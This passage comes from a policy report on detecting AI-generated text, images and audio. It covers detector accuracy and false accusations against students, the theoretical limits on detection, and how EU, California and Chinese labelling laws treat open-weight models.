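A separate test on MAGE, in which only the subject changed, showed one reason. The classifier gave most human text on unfamiliar subjects a near-certain AI score, and a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging that text also misses most AI text. Training on several collections at once helped but left a large gap. A few labelled examples from the new subject recovered part of the loss. An editor who checks the same kind of document every week could supply those examples, but they wouldn't be available to someone checking a single strange email.

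Commercial detectors do far better than open-source ones, probably because their makers train them on larger and more varied data. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the commercial detector Pangram had near-zero error rates, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

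Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and a third commercial detector, Originality.ai. The human sample was 495 passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing that 99 authors produced before ChatGPT existed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that each detector missed at most 0.7% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages, but Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Detection rates fell sharply when the models received samples of an author's writing to imitate.

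*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still make no mistakes on 200 of them about 13% of the time.

These tests also use text that is wholly human or wholly AI-made, unlike the text most verifiers check. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had called AI and half human. The detectors disagreed about 118 articles, and nobody knows which was right. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had called the article AI and GPTZero called it human.

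Text length also affects accuracy. The *MELD* detector caught 97.5% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate on data like its training data. But at its preset threshold for everyday use, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of human texts of 192 words or fewer.

### Edited and disguised text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each published abstract and, separately, write a new one from the article. They then ran both AI versions through Undetectable AI, a humanizer service that rewords text to evade detectors. These are the results for 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

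| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, rewritten by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Karr and colleagues use the second row to represent permitted editing, and conclude that honest users of AI are more likely to be punished than cheats who use a humanizer. That is partly fair, but their prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, so Gemini rewrote the abstracts instead of correcting their grammar. A flag on one of these abstracts correctly shows that AI chose much of the wording, but not who did the research, and a teacher who treats it as proof of cheating has misread it.

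The last row shows the more serious problem for anyone checking people who have a reason to cheat. The humanizer lengthened the average abstract from 180 words to 229, and nobody checked whether it preserved the meaning, but a student in a hurry might not care.

Lighter editing is less effective at evading detection. eSchool News (2025) describes a test that compared five detectors with five experts in language and AI. The last round used articles in which researchers had replaced words and phrases that sounded like AI. Pangram identified 99.3% of AI articles across the whole test and was the only detector to beat all five experts. A verifier should therefore expect a good detector to catch someone who swaps a few words, but not someone who pays for a purpose-built evasion tool.

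### Looking for traces in pictures, sound and video

Most image generators produce a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it. Enlarging leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a camera sensor wouldn't produce. A detector can expose them by subtracting from each pixel the average of its neighbours, which removes most of the visible scene and leaves fine texture. It can also compute a Fourier transform, which breaks the picture into coarse and fine patterns, and look for unnatural regularity among them.

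In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in a small detector called MAFDNet. It compares the original picture with five filtered versions, which isolate details such as fine texture and the differences between colours, and adds statistics from the Fourier transform. Removing any one filter lowered its accuracy by five to seven percentage points, so the traces seem to complement each other.

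A verifier can also look for physical inconsistencies, such as shadows that imply two suns, reflections that don't match the room, or parallel lines that fail to meet at a single vanishing point. Farid's team examined lighting and shading in the McConnell photograph. These clues survive compression better than pixel patterns do because they depend on the scene's contents rather than exact pixel values. But checking them takes an expert's time, and generators keep getting better at light and perspective.

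In synthetic speech, the traces often come from the vocoder, the component that turns a rough map of frequencies into a sound wave. Some lie in high frequencies that phone calls and messaging apps discard. Synthetic video also has flicker between frames and lip movements that don't quite match the sounds. Like image detectors, audio and video detectors have performed worse outside the laboratory. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes from 2024, the AUROC of open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower than on older benchmarks for images, audio and video.

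### New generators and real circulation

Two tests from autumn 2026 show how image detectors have fared since. Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and paired them with the same number of real photographs. They converted every file to JPEG and removed its metadata so that detectors couldn't learn to recognise the format instead of the picture.

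The first test used 15 published detectors exactly as released. None got more than 55.4% right, where guessing would get 50%. Most labeled almost every picture real, and three caught at most 0.2% of the AI pictures.

Retraining on 5% of the collection greatly improved MAFDNet, which then classified 88.5% of the rest correctly. That is still a weak result for a fact-checker, because it wrongly flagged about 10% of the photographs. The result is also weak evidence of how MAFDNet would handle unfamiliar generators, because the same 26 generators produced both the training and test pictures. On two other collections, which included generators MAFDNet had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3%, and it wrongly flagged 47% of the real photographs in the second.

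In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pictures as people had encountered them, leaving screenshots and compressed copies unaltered. They collected 600 images with documented AI use from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. One picture came from a person who had to show that a fire hazard was gone and had apparently used AI to remove two parked vehicles from the photograph.

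| Kind of detector | Number tested | AI images caught, average | Photographs wrongly flagged, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Language models specialised in image forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose models that read images | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% |

Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, an ordinary AI model, performed best, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. The visual detectors did much worse here than on earlier benchmarks. PE-518, for example, averaged 95% accuracy on eight other collections, with AI images and photographs weighted equally, but 61% on this one. Changing its threshold would not have restored its accuracy, because it also became worse at ranking fakes above photographs.

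General-purpose models probably do better partly because they can draw on knowledge of the world. Kimi-K3's response to a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire mentioned that the sign had survived the wildfire. This isn't detection from the pixels, and it won't help with an invented scene on an ordinary street. The models also use the text and images around a picture. For 126 images in posts or collages, GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% of the fakes when given the full file and 34% after the researchers cropped it to the picture alone. Some of the older visual detectors improved with cropping, presumably because the surrounding text had interfered with detection.

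The sample, like Rijsbosch and colleagues' count of deepfakes on social platforms, includes only fakes that someone had already exposed, so the real detection rate could be lower.

### A limit on any detector

Better models might eventually make detection impossible. Tewari explains why the gap between human and AI output could close, and Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues had already quantified how this would limit detection in 2023. Their proof uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

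A detector in effect chooses a set of texts to flag. Its true-positive rate is the probability that AI text falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that human text does. The true-positive rate can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text.

AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, is also the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A detector that guesses follows the diagonal, which has an area of 1/2 beneath it. The best possible curve lies TV above the diagonal, which adds an area of TV. But no rate can exceed 1, and this cuts off a triangle with an area of TV²/2. Therefore

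AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. At a 1% false-positive rate, it can catch at most 21% of AI text.

The bound doesn't determine how large TV is, but a detector's measured accuracy puts a lower limit on it. In Epoch AI's test, two detectors caught at least 99.3% of plain AI passages and flagged no human ones, which implies that TV for that kind of text is close to 1. The bound therefore has little bearing on ordinary chatbot prose today. The humanizer's success doesn't prove that the bound limits detection of humanized text, because a better detector might find a difference that Pangram and GPTZero missed. The bound matters more for very short messages, where a person and a model could easily write the same words, and for models that imitate a particular author.

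Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that a verifier often has more than one sample. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and this is the only difference, so TV is 0.2. The verifier learns very little from one post. But among 100 independent posts from one account, the feature should appear about 60 times if AI wrote them and 40 times if a person did. Flagging every account with more than 50 would misclassify less than 3% of AI accounts and less than 3% of human ones. With enough independent samples, any TV above zero allows reliable detection.

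Longer texts help for the same reason, though the sentences of one essay aren't independent of each other, so 100 sentences provide less evidence than 100 separate posts. The reply is convincing for a platform with an account's full history or a teacher with a year of homework, but it doesn't help a reader with a single anonymous post. It also assumes that all the samples come from one source, so the signal is considerably weaker when someone writes half their posts themselves.

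### False accusations

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. These are self-reports, and some of the accusations may have come from a teacher's hunch rather than software.

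Judging by eye isn't a safe alternative. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to identify AI-written essays. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, measured against GPTZero's classifications. They also gave lower marks to essays they thought AI had written, and the penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for quality.

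The way detection software presents its results can mislead. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Turnitin, which many schools use, has acknowledged a 4% false-positive rate on individual sentences. If those errors were independent, a 30-sentence essay written entirely by a person would have a 71% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. A teacher who doesn't know this could easily take one highlighted sentence as proof of AI use.

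The longest-running dispute concerns people who write in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native speakers but were nearly perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays by non-native speakers. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that the detectors were penalizing a limited vocabulary.

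The two groups of essays also differed in age, topic and purpose, so language may not be the whole explanation. Turnitin replied that its own detector showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Independent evidence now points the same way. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays to an American master's program in public policy. Among people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. They found no evidence of a higher rate of false flags for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

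Park, Jeong and Kim (*Style as a Confound*, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company, which employs one of the three researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ran from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest methods. The detectors that flag nearly everything probably just have badly set thresholds, but several between the extremes would look plausible to a school, such as Fast-DetectGPT, which wrongly flagged 25%, and a trained classifier built on MAGE, which wrongly flagged 17%.

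Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor, which kept the author and subject the same. Editing cut the MAGE classifier's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. So the quality of a writer's English affects some detectors, but not all in the same direction.

The 2023 finding still applies to many free tools but no longer describes the best commercial detectors well. Schools that use those free tools put students' records at serious risk. The applicants in Isley and colleagues' study were strong candidates for a competitive program, though, so the result may not hold for beginners in English.

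There is less evidence on autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI built in 2019 for its GPT-2 model. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. That gap is statistically significant but amounts to four more posts per thousand. The detector is also obsolete, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to Pangram.

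Careless file preparation also causes errors. Before their analysis, Isley and colleagues removed page headers and essay questions so that the detector would analyze only the applicant's words. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An admissions office that uploaded the raw files would accuse some of those applicants of using AI.

### Open weights and the hidden need for access

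Checking a file with a forensic detector requires no cooperation from the developer or the operator, but building the detector requires samples of AI output.

Someone building a detector can download an open-weight model and generate as many examples as their hardware allows. Ding and colleagues ran 15 of their 26 generators on their own computers, reached six others through companies' paid interfaces, and reused pictures from an earlier benchmark for the last five to save money. For text, the verifier can also run an open-weight model directly to get the exact probabilities that DetectGPT relies on. A closed model's provider may not reveal them, in which case the detector has to score the text with a substitute model.

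A company that sells access to a closed model unintentionally gives detector builders a source of training samples. If it barred them, or offered the model to only a few customers, they would have to train on whatever labelled output they could find online. Detectors can perform poorly when their training data falls behind, as the 15 that scored near 50% did. If a government or criminal group keeps a model to itself, detector builders get no samples from it until someone identifies its output.

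Open weights also help people who want to avoid detection, because anyone can fine-tune a model into a variant whose output no detector has seen. This probably matters more for text than for images. Fine-tuning an image generator usually leaves its enlarging step unchanged, so the variant may keep the pixel traces of its parent. Ding and colleagues mention Community Forensics, a training collection drawn from thousands of generators, which is one way to prepare detectors for many variants at once. Fine-tuning a text model on someone's emails changes its choice of words, which is the only evidence a text detector has. Epoch AI's detectors struggled even when the models had been given samples of an author's writing but not retrained.

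A more determined user can train a model to evade a detector by rewarding it for text that the detector classifies as human. The trained model can also reword text from ChatGPT or Claude. Training it takes only a downloaded model and many queries to the detector, so a detector maker that offers unlimited free checks makes evasion easier. Limiting the number of checks would slow the training, but it would also turn away teachers and fact-checkers with many files to examine.

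## Whose cooperation does the law require?

Most provenance schemes depend on someone who gains little by helping. The European Union, California and China have each passed laws that require some of these parties to cooperate. The laws all bind companies that run AI services for the public, but they differ in how they treat almost everyone else.

| Party | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
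| Company running a public AI service | mark output and make it detectable | put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video; offer a free checking tool | add visible and hidden labels |
| Developer who publishes only model weights | encouraged to mark | apparently the same duties as a company running a service | no specific duty |
| Business that uses an AI tool | disclose deepfakes and some text | no specific duty | declare AI content when posting it |
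| Private person running a downloaded model | exempt from disclosure | no duty, unless they publish a model or receive a notice | declare AI content when posting it |
| Site that offers downloads | no duty | from 2027, not knowingly offer AI systems that lack the disclosures | app stores must check apps |
| Large online platform | encouraged to preserve marks | from 2027, read, show and preserve provenance data | label confirmed, possible and suspected AI content |
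| Maker of cameras and phones | no duty | from 2028, add a hidden disclosure by default | no duty |

The table covers only rules about marking and labelling. Someone who uses a fake for fraud or defamation may be breaking other laws, whether or not the file has a mark.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider, such as OpenAI, develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. It must make sure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as AI-made. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, as an advertising agency does when it makes a fake celebrity endorsement with ChatGPT. It must tell its audience when it publishes a deepfake. It must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody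 takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted on July 20, set out who counts as a provider and who counts as a deployer. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

For open-weight models, the act's requirements depend largely on whether the developer releases an AI system or only an AI model. The act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50, so a group that gives away a complete image generator has to make it mark its pictures. Under the act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The Commission concludes that a developer who publishes only a model under an open licence has no duty under Article 50.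 It encourages these developers to build in marking where feasible, partly because this would help the companies that build on their models.

The duty then passes to whoever turns the model into a product. A start-up that puts a downloaded image model into an app and sells the app under its own name is a provider, as is a company that retrains someone else's system and offers the result as its own. For the most powerful models, which the act treats as posing systemic risk, the Commission says marking may also be one of the safety measures the developer must take under a different article.

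The act doesn't require people to disclose anything when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media. If the person behind the McConnell picture had been a European posting for fun, they would not have had to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so the disclosure requirement could apply to many of the TikTok accounts that AI Forensics studied.

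The exemption covers only a deployer's duties. A person who downloads bare weights and sets them up to run at home has arguably built an AI system for their own use, and a provider who does that must mark the output. But the Commission's examples of such providers are companies and public bodies, and no regulator could realistically check home computers.

Under the AI Act, a platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the Act doesn't hold them liable if they don't. The EU's Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so.

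Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the outcome "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can fully obey the marking rule while someone who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. That criticism seems right. The rule requires a mark when the file leaves the generator, but nobody after that has to read it unless a deployer publishes the file.

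#### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but it doesn't name a technique. The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content describes how a company can comply. Signatories combine signed metadata with a watermark. For text, this requirement starts above 200 tokens. The code allows logs only as an optional supplement and treats forensic detection as too immature to rely on.

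European policy relies almost entirely on schemes that need the operator's help when the content is made. That is sensible for ChatGPT or Gemini, whose operators are companies that regulators can identify and fine. It does little about content from a private copy of a model, for which forensic detection may be the only option left.

The code makes an exception for signing keys when a system runs locally. Verifiers lose little from this because, as Young and colleagues explained, a signature made on a user's own PC can't be trusted anyway.

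By February 2, 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detection interoperable. Today a fact-checker with a suspicious picture has to try one company's page after another. Shared detection should reduce that work, though it won't help with a generator whose operator never signed the code or never added a mark.

#### What changed on December 2

The marking duty began on August 2, 2026, but only for systems new to the EU market. According to Ball, the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of existing systems four more months. That period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and a provider that doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

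Older chatbots and image generators must therefore mark their output as new ones do. An operator can make that change quickly on its own servers. But an open-source image generator that somebody downloaded in 2024 will keep making unmarked pictures, even if its provider changes the official version.

A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on the same day, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban covers both offering and using such a system, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding a mark in the image.

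### California

*SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for state legislators, describes a three-step plan. AI companies label their content as fake, a significant share of real content is labeled as real, and platforms show both labels prominently. California has divided the work among three statutes, which together make up the California AI Transparency Act. The original 2024 statute gave large AI providers duties that began on August 2, 2026. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, extended the act to platforms, model-hosting sites and makers of recording devices. Senate Bill 1000 then rewrote the providers' duties.

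Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. Its largest change is to who counts as a covered provider. The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The new text drops that threshold and covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can access in California (CalMatters, 2026).

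California's act, unlike the EU's, doesn't separate models from systems. It defines a generative AI system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, and elsewhere refers to sites where people download a system's "model weights". A laboratory that publishes only weights therefore seems to be a covered provider, as does a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and uploads the result.

A covered provider has two main duties. First, it must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio clip that its system creates or alters, as far as this is technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also include a unique identifier and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Second, the provider must offer a free tool that lets anyone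 check a file for these disclosures. Neither duty covers text, such as student essays.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes through the other changes:

- A provider can meet the second duty by sending people to another organisation's checking tool. This matters most to small developers, who could hardly run one themselves.
- Minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing or changing the colours, no longer count as AI alterations. The change should prevent some of the misleading labels that photographers complained about on Instagram, though removing a passer-by with an AI tool would still count.
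- Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.
- The hidden disclosure must follow widely recognised industry standards.

The visible label was the most disputed of these. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, wanted to keep it because it is the easiest disclosure for an ordinary person to notice. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. The labelling research that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite supports Becker's worry, but removing the option makes readers depend even more on platforms to make hidden marks visible.

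The standards requirement fixes a mismatch between the earlier laws. From 2027, platforms have to read provenance data only if it follows an established standard, but the 2024 act let AI companies design their own marks. A company could have complied with the 2024 act by adding a mark that no platform had to look for.

Voice tools for people who can't speak raised a harder problem. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told legislators that labelling the speech of someone with ALS as AI-generated would misdescribe words the person chose, and could reveal their disability. Until 2029, the enacted law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. The penalty for falsely claiming the exemption is $50,000 a day, ten times the ordinary rate.

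#### Platforms and devices

*AB 853* (CalMatters, 2025), the 2025 amendment, sets the duties on other parties. From January 1, 2027, a large online platform must check whether the content it distributes carries standard provenance data, tell users when reliable data shows that AI or a camera made the content, and let users inspect the data. The platform also may not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature if keeping it is technically feasible.

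A platform counts as large if it had more than 2 million unique monthly users in the past year. The definition covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that let a user send something to more than 100 people at once. It may therefore cover group chats in encrypted apps, where the app on the phone would have to do the checking.

These rules target the failures that labelling audits have found most often. A platform that reads credentials but doesn't show them, or deletes them from the copy it serves, would break the law. But platforms don't have to run a classifier, so they have no obligation to act on a file that arrives without a mark.

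Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that devices they first produce for sale in California from January 1, 2028 embed, by default, a hidden disclosure of the maker, the device and the time of capture. The requirement applies only where it is feasible under an established standard, and users can turn the disclosure off. Phones already in use aren't affected, so most genuine photographs will lack a disclosure for years after 2028.

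The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and for providers, large platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation. A full year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, which is trivial for Google but ruinous for a hobbyist. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

The Governor of California's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), also lists a new ban on deleting digital watermarks. The ban covers people who receive a marked file and remove the mark, whom the Transparency Act largely does not regulate. An earlier version of the 2025 amendment would have banned tools designed mainly for removing disclosures, but legislators cut that provision before passing the amendment.

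### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies, and a mandatory national standard gives the technical details. The measures put duties on more parties than the EU's rules do, and cover text as well as pictures, sound and video.

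A company that generates content for the public has to add two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic, which service made it and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. If a user asks for a file without the visible label, the company can provide it but must make the user's own labelling duty clear and keep a record of who received the file for at least six months. This is the closest any of the three systems comes to requiring a log, but the record is for the authorities and fact-checkers can't search it.

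Platforms have to sort uploads into three categories:

- If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If the metadata has no label but the uploader declares AI use, the platform says the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

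The platform also writes its own name and a content number into the metadata, so the next platform should receive a file that still has a label. The categories are better than a single "AI" label because viewers can see how strong the evidence is. They also give platform classifiers a role, which neither the EU nor California does. The third category is the weakness, because a hoaxer who strips the metadata and declares nothing ends up there, and the measures don't specify how hard a platform must look for traces or how accurate it must be.

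App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials before they list it. Anyone who posts AI content has to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. No one may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

China's law comes closest to covering a person with a downloaded model, because the user's duty to declare applies when they post, whichever model made the content. Someone who intends to deceive will break the rule, but the authorities can then punish the missing label without proving what harm the content did.

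Enforcement so far has consisted largely of campaigns. In February 2026 the regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed hundreds of thousands of items over AI content posted without labels. These figures don't measure what share of unlabelled content the authorities or the platforms found. A system that relies on users to declare AI content also needs a way to identify them, which Chinese platforms have because they must verify users' real identities. The rule would be much weaker in a country without that requirement, and adding the requirement would end anonymous posting there.

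### Who is responsible for a private copy?

Suppose someone downloads only the weights of an image model, runs them at home, makes a picture of a senator on life support, and posts it for fun from an anonymous account.

In the EU, the person has no duty to disclose. The developer was only encouraged to add a mark, and the platform was only encouraged to preserve any existing mark, but there was none. Nobody has broken Article 50 unless the person counts as a provider, which is a strained reading.

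In California, the provider's duties don't apply to the person, because they made a picture, not an AI system. The duties would apply to the developer, whose model should have added a hidden disclosure if feasible. From 2027, the site that offered the weights could also be liable if it knew the disclosure was missing. The platform has no provenance data to read or preserve.

In China, the person broke the rules by posting without a declaration. The platform should have marked the picture as suspected AI-generated content if it noticed traces of AI.

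Only California's act requires cooperation from parties who act before the picture exists. It also imposes limited duties after a model's release. A provider that licenses its system must notify the licensee of the licensee's obligations. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licence or to send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and the provider reports to the attorney general if it hears nothing or learns that the licensee did neither. But the provider doesn't have to monitor anyone, and the procedure doesn't cover anonymous downloaders because they aren't identifiable, so it suits a company that licenses a model to another company much better than it suits the hoaxer.

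### Could model hosts close the gap?

Most people get open-weight models from a few sites, above all Hugging Face, so a rule for those sites would apply to a handful of known companies instead of millions of unknown users. Under California's one-sentence rule, from January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures. The rule covers websites and apps of any size that offer a system's code or weights for download by California residents.

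Senate Bill 1000 left this sentence unchanged but greatly widened its effect. When the act covered only providers with a million monthly users, a host could reasonably worry about only a few well-known models. Now that the threshold is gone, the sentence seems to cover every image, video and audio generator on the host's site, including thousands of variants made by hobbyists.

It is harder to say whether a set of weights can "place" a disclosure at all, because software that runs alongside the model adds signed metadata and most watermarks. If a host may count the code that a developer supplies with the weights, many models could comply, but a user could delete the marking step in minutes, so the rule would do little to stop a hoaxer. If the weights themselves must produce the mark, the developer needs a method like Stable Signature. Very few released image models have one, so hosting sites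 could have to remove nearly all their image generators.

The word "knowingly", which legislators added in 2025, softens the second possibility. Without it, a host would have been liable for models it had never examined. But the word may also make a host that runs no tests safer from liability than one that does, at least until somebody sends it a complaint. A better rule would require the host to take specific steps, such as making developers state whether a model marks its output and running a quick test on the most downloaded models. China asks something similar of app stores.

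The penalty is also unclear. A host that breaks the rule owes $5,000 per violation, but the clause that counts each day as a separate violation lists providers, platforms and device makers, not hosts. If each model is one violation, a host that knowingly offered 1,000 unmarked models would owe $5 million. If each download is one, the total has no practical limit. A cautious lawyer might advise a host to block Californians from downloading generators altogether.

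Even a clear and well-enforced rule would leave most of the gap open for some time. It can't recall models that people have already downloaded or stop somebody from fine-tuning a compliant model until the mark fades, and copies can move to file-sharing networks or to hosts abroad that ignore California. But it could change the default, so that an ordinary person who downloads a popular generator next year gets one that marks its pictures. That would help with careless sharing, which is most of what platforms have to label.

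### The open-source objections

In June 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to Senate Bill 1000. The draft at the time required developers to revoke a downstream user's licence if the user stopped complying. The coalition argued that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, and that developers build on each other's work because nobody can later withdraw permission.

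Kühn (2026) rejected this in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. Kühn argued that the companies had misdescribed how free-software licences work, and that the point was moot because their AI systems aren't free software. The GNU General Public License does end for a user who breaks its terms. But the Apache licence, under which many open-weight models are released, grants copyright permission that is expressly irrevocable, whether or not the model counts as free software. The coalition had therefore identified a real problem with the draft, though a narrower one than it suggested.

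The legislators largely conceded that a developer has no power to withdraw the licence. Under the enacted text, a developer who learns of a violation can send a notice instead of ending the licence, and the statute then requires the licensee to fix the system or stop using it.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the bill made developers police everyone downstream. The draft it criticised already freed developers from monitoring licensees and limited their duty to licensees they could identify. The enacted text also requires licensees who receive a notice to report what they did, but developers must still report licensees who don't comply. TechNet also asked for an exemption for systems that developers supply to businesses, but the enacted text doesn't include one.

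Removing the user threshold is likely to trouble small developers more than the licensing clause does, because it extends a rule for perhaps a dozen large companies to anybody who publishes a generator. Supporters wanted this broader coverage. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy welcomed a law that makes all creators of generative systems responsible for hidden disclosures, and the Assembly committee noted in its analysis that people have used open-source models to build cheap apps that turn pictures of classmates into fake nudes. Exempting small developers would exempt many of the tools used for this abuse.

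Legislators knew the marks were fragile. The same analysis describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and says that screenshots and ordinary editing programs can remove a mark fairly easily. It also warns that someone can pass a real picture through a generator to have it marked as fake. To accommodate developers who can't meet the standard, legislators included the phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible", which now applies to the whole duty to add a disclosure.

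For a downloadable model, that phrase could be read two ways. A developer might argue that it owes no disclosure at all, because no mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove once users hold the weights. A prosecutor might answer that the developer still has to add the most durable mark available. If the developer's argument wins, a host arguably has no reason to refuse the model either, because a system excused from the disclosure isn't violating the rule. The open-weight gap in California would then be nearly as wide as in Europe. It may take a court case to settle which reading is right.

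## How much AI content can the schemes catch together when open-weight models are in use?

A watermark or credential identifies a piece of AI content only if the operator adds it, it survives the journey to the verifier, and the verifier's detector can read it. Coverage, the share of all AI content in circulation that a scheme identifies, is therefore a product of three shares:

coverage = m × s × d

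Here m is the share of AI content from operators that mark their output, s is the share of those marks that survive distribution, and d is the share of surviving marks that the detector reads.

With the invented values m = 0.8, s = 0.5 and d = 0.9, coverage is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The scheme misses almost two-thirds of AI content, even though most operators cooperate and the detector is good. A perfect detector would raise coverage only to 0.40, but coverage would rise to 0.72 if platforms never destroyed a mark.

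People who want to deceive can pick a model that adds no mark. If only 20% of their content comes from operators that mark, coverage of their content is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is generous, because it assumes that deceivers who use a marked model never try to remove the mark. Even if platforms preserved every mark and every detector worked, the scheme would still miss the other 80%.

### What a missing mark means

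Suppose AI made 300 of 1,000 items, and no human-made item carries a mark. At a coverage of 0.36, the detector identifies 108 of the AI items. The other 192 are among 892 unmarked items, so an unmarked item still has about a 21.5% chance of being AI-made. If deceivers made all 300, the detector identifies only 27, and the chance is 273 in 973, or about 28%. In general, if π is the AI-made share of all items and c is coverage, then

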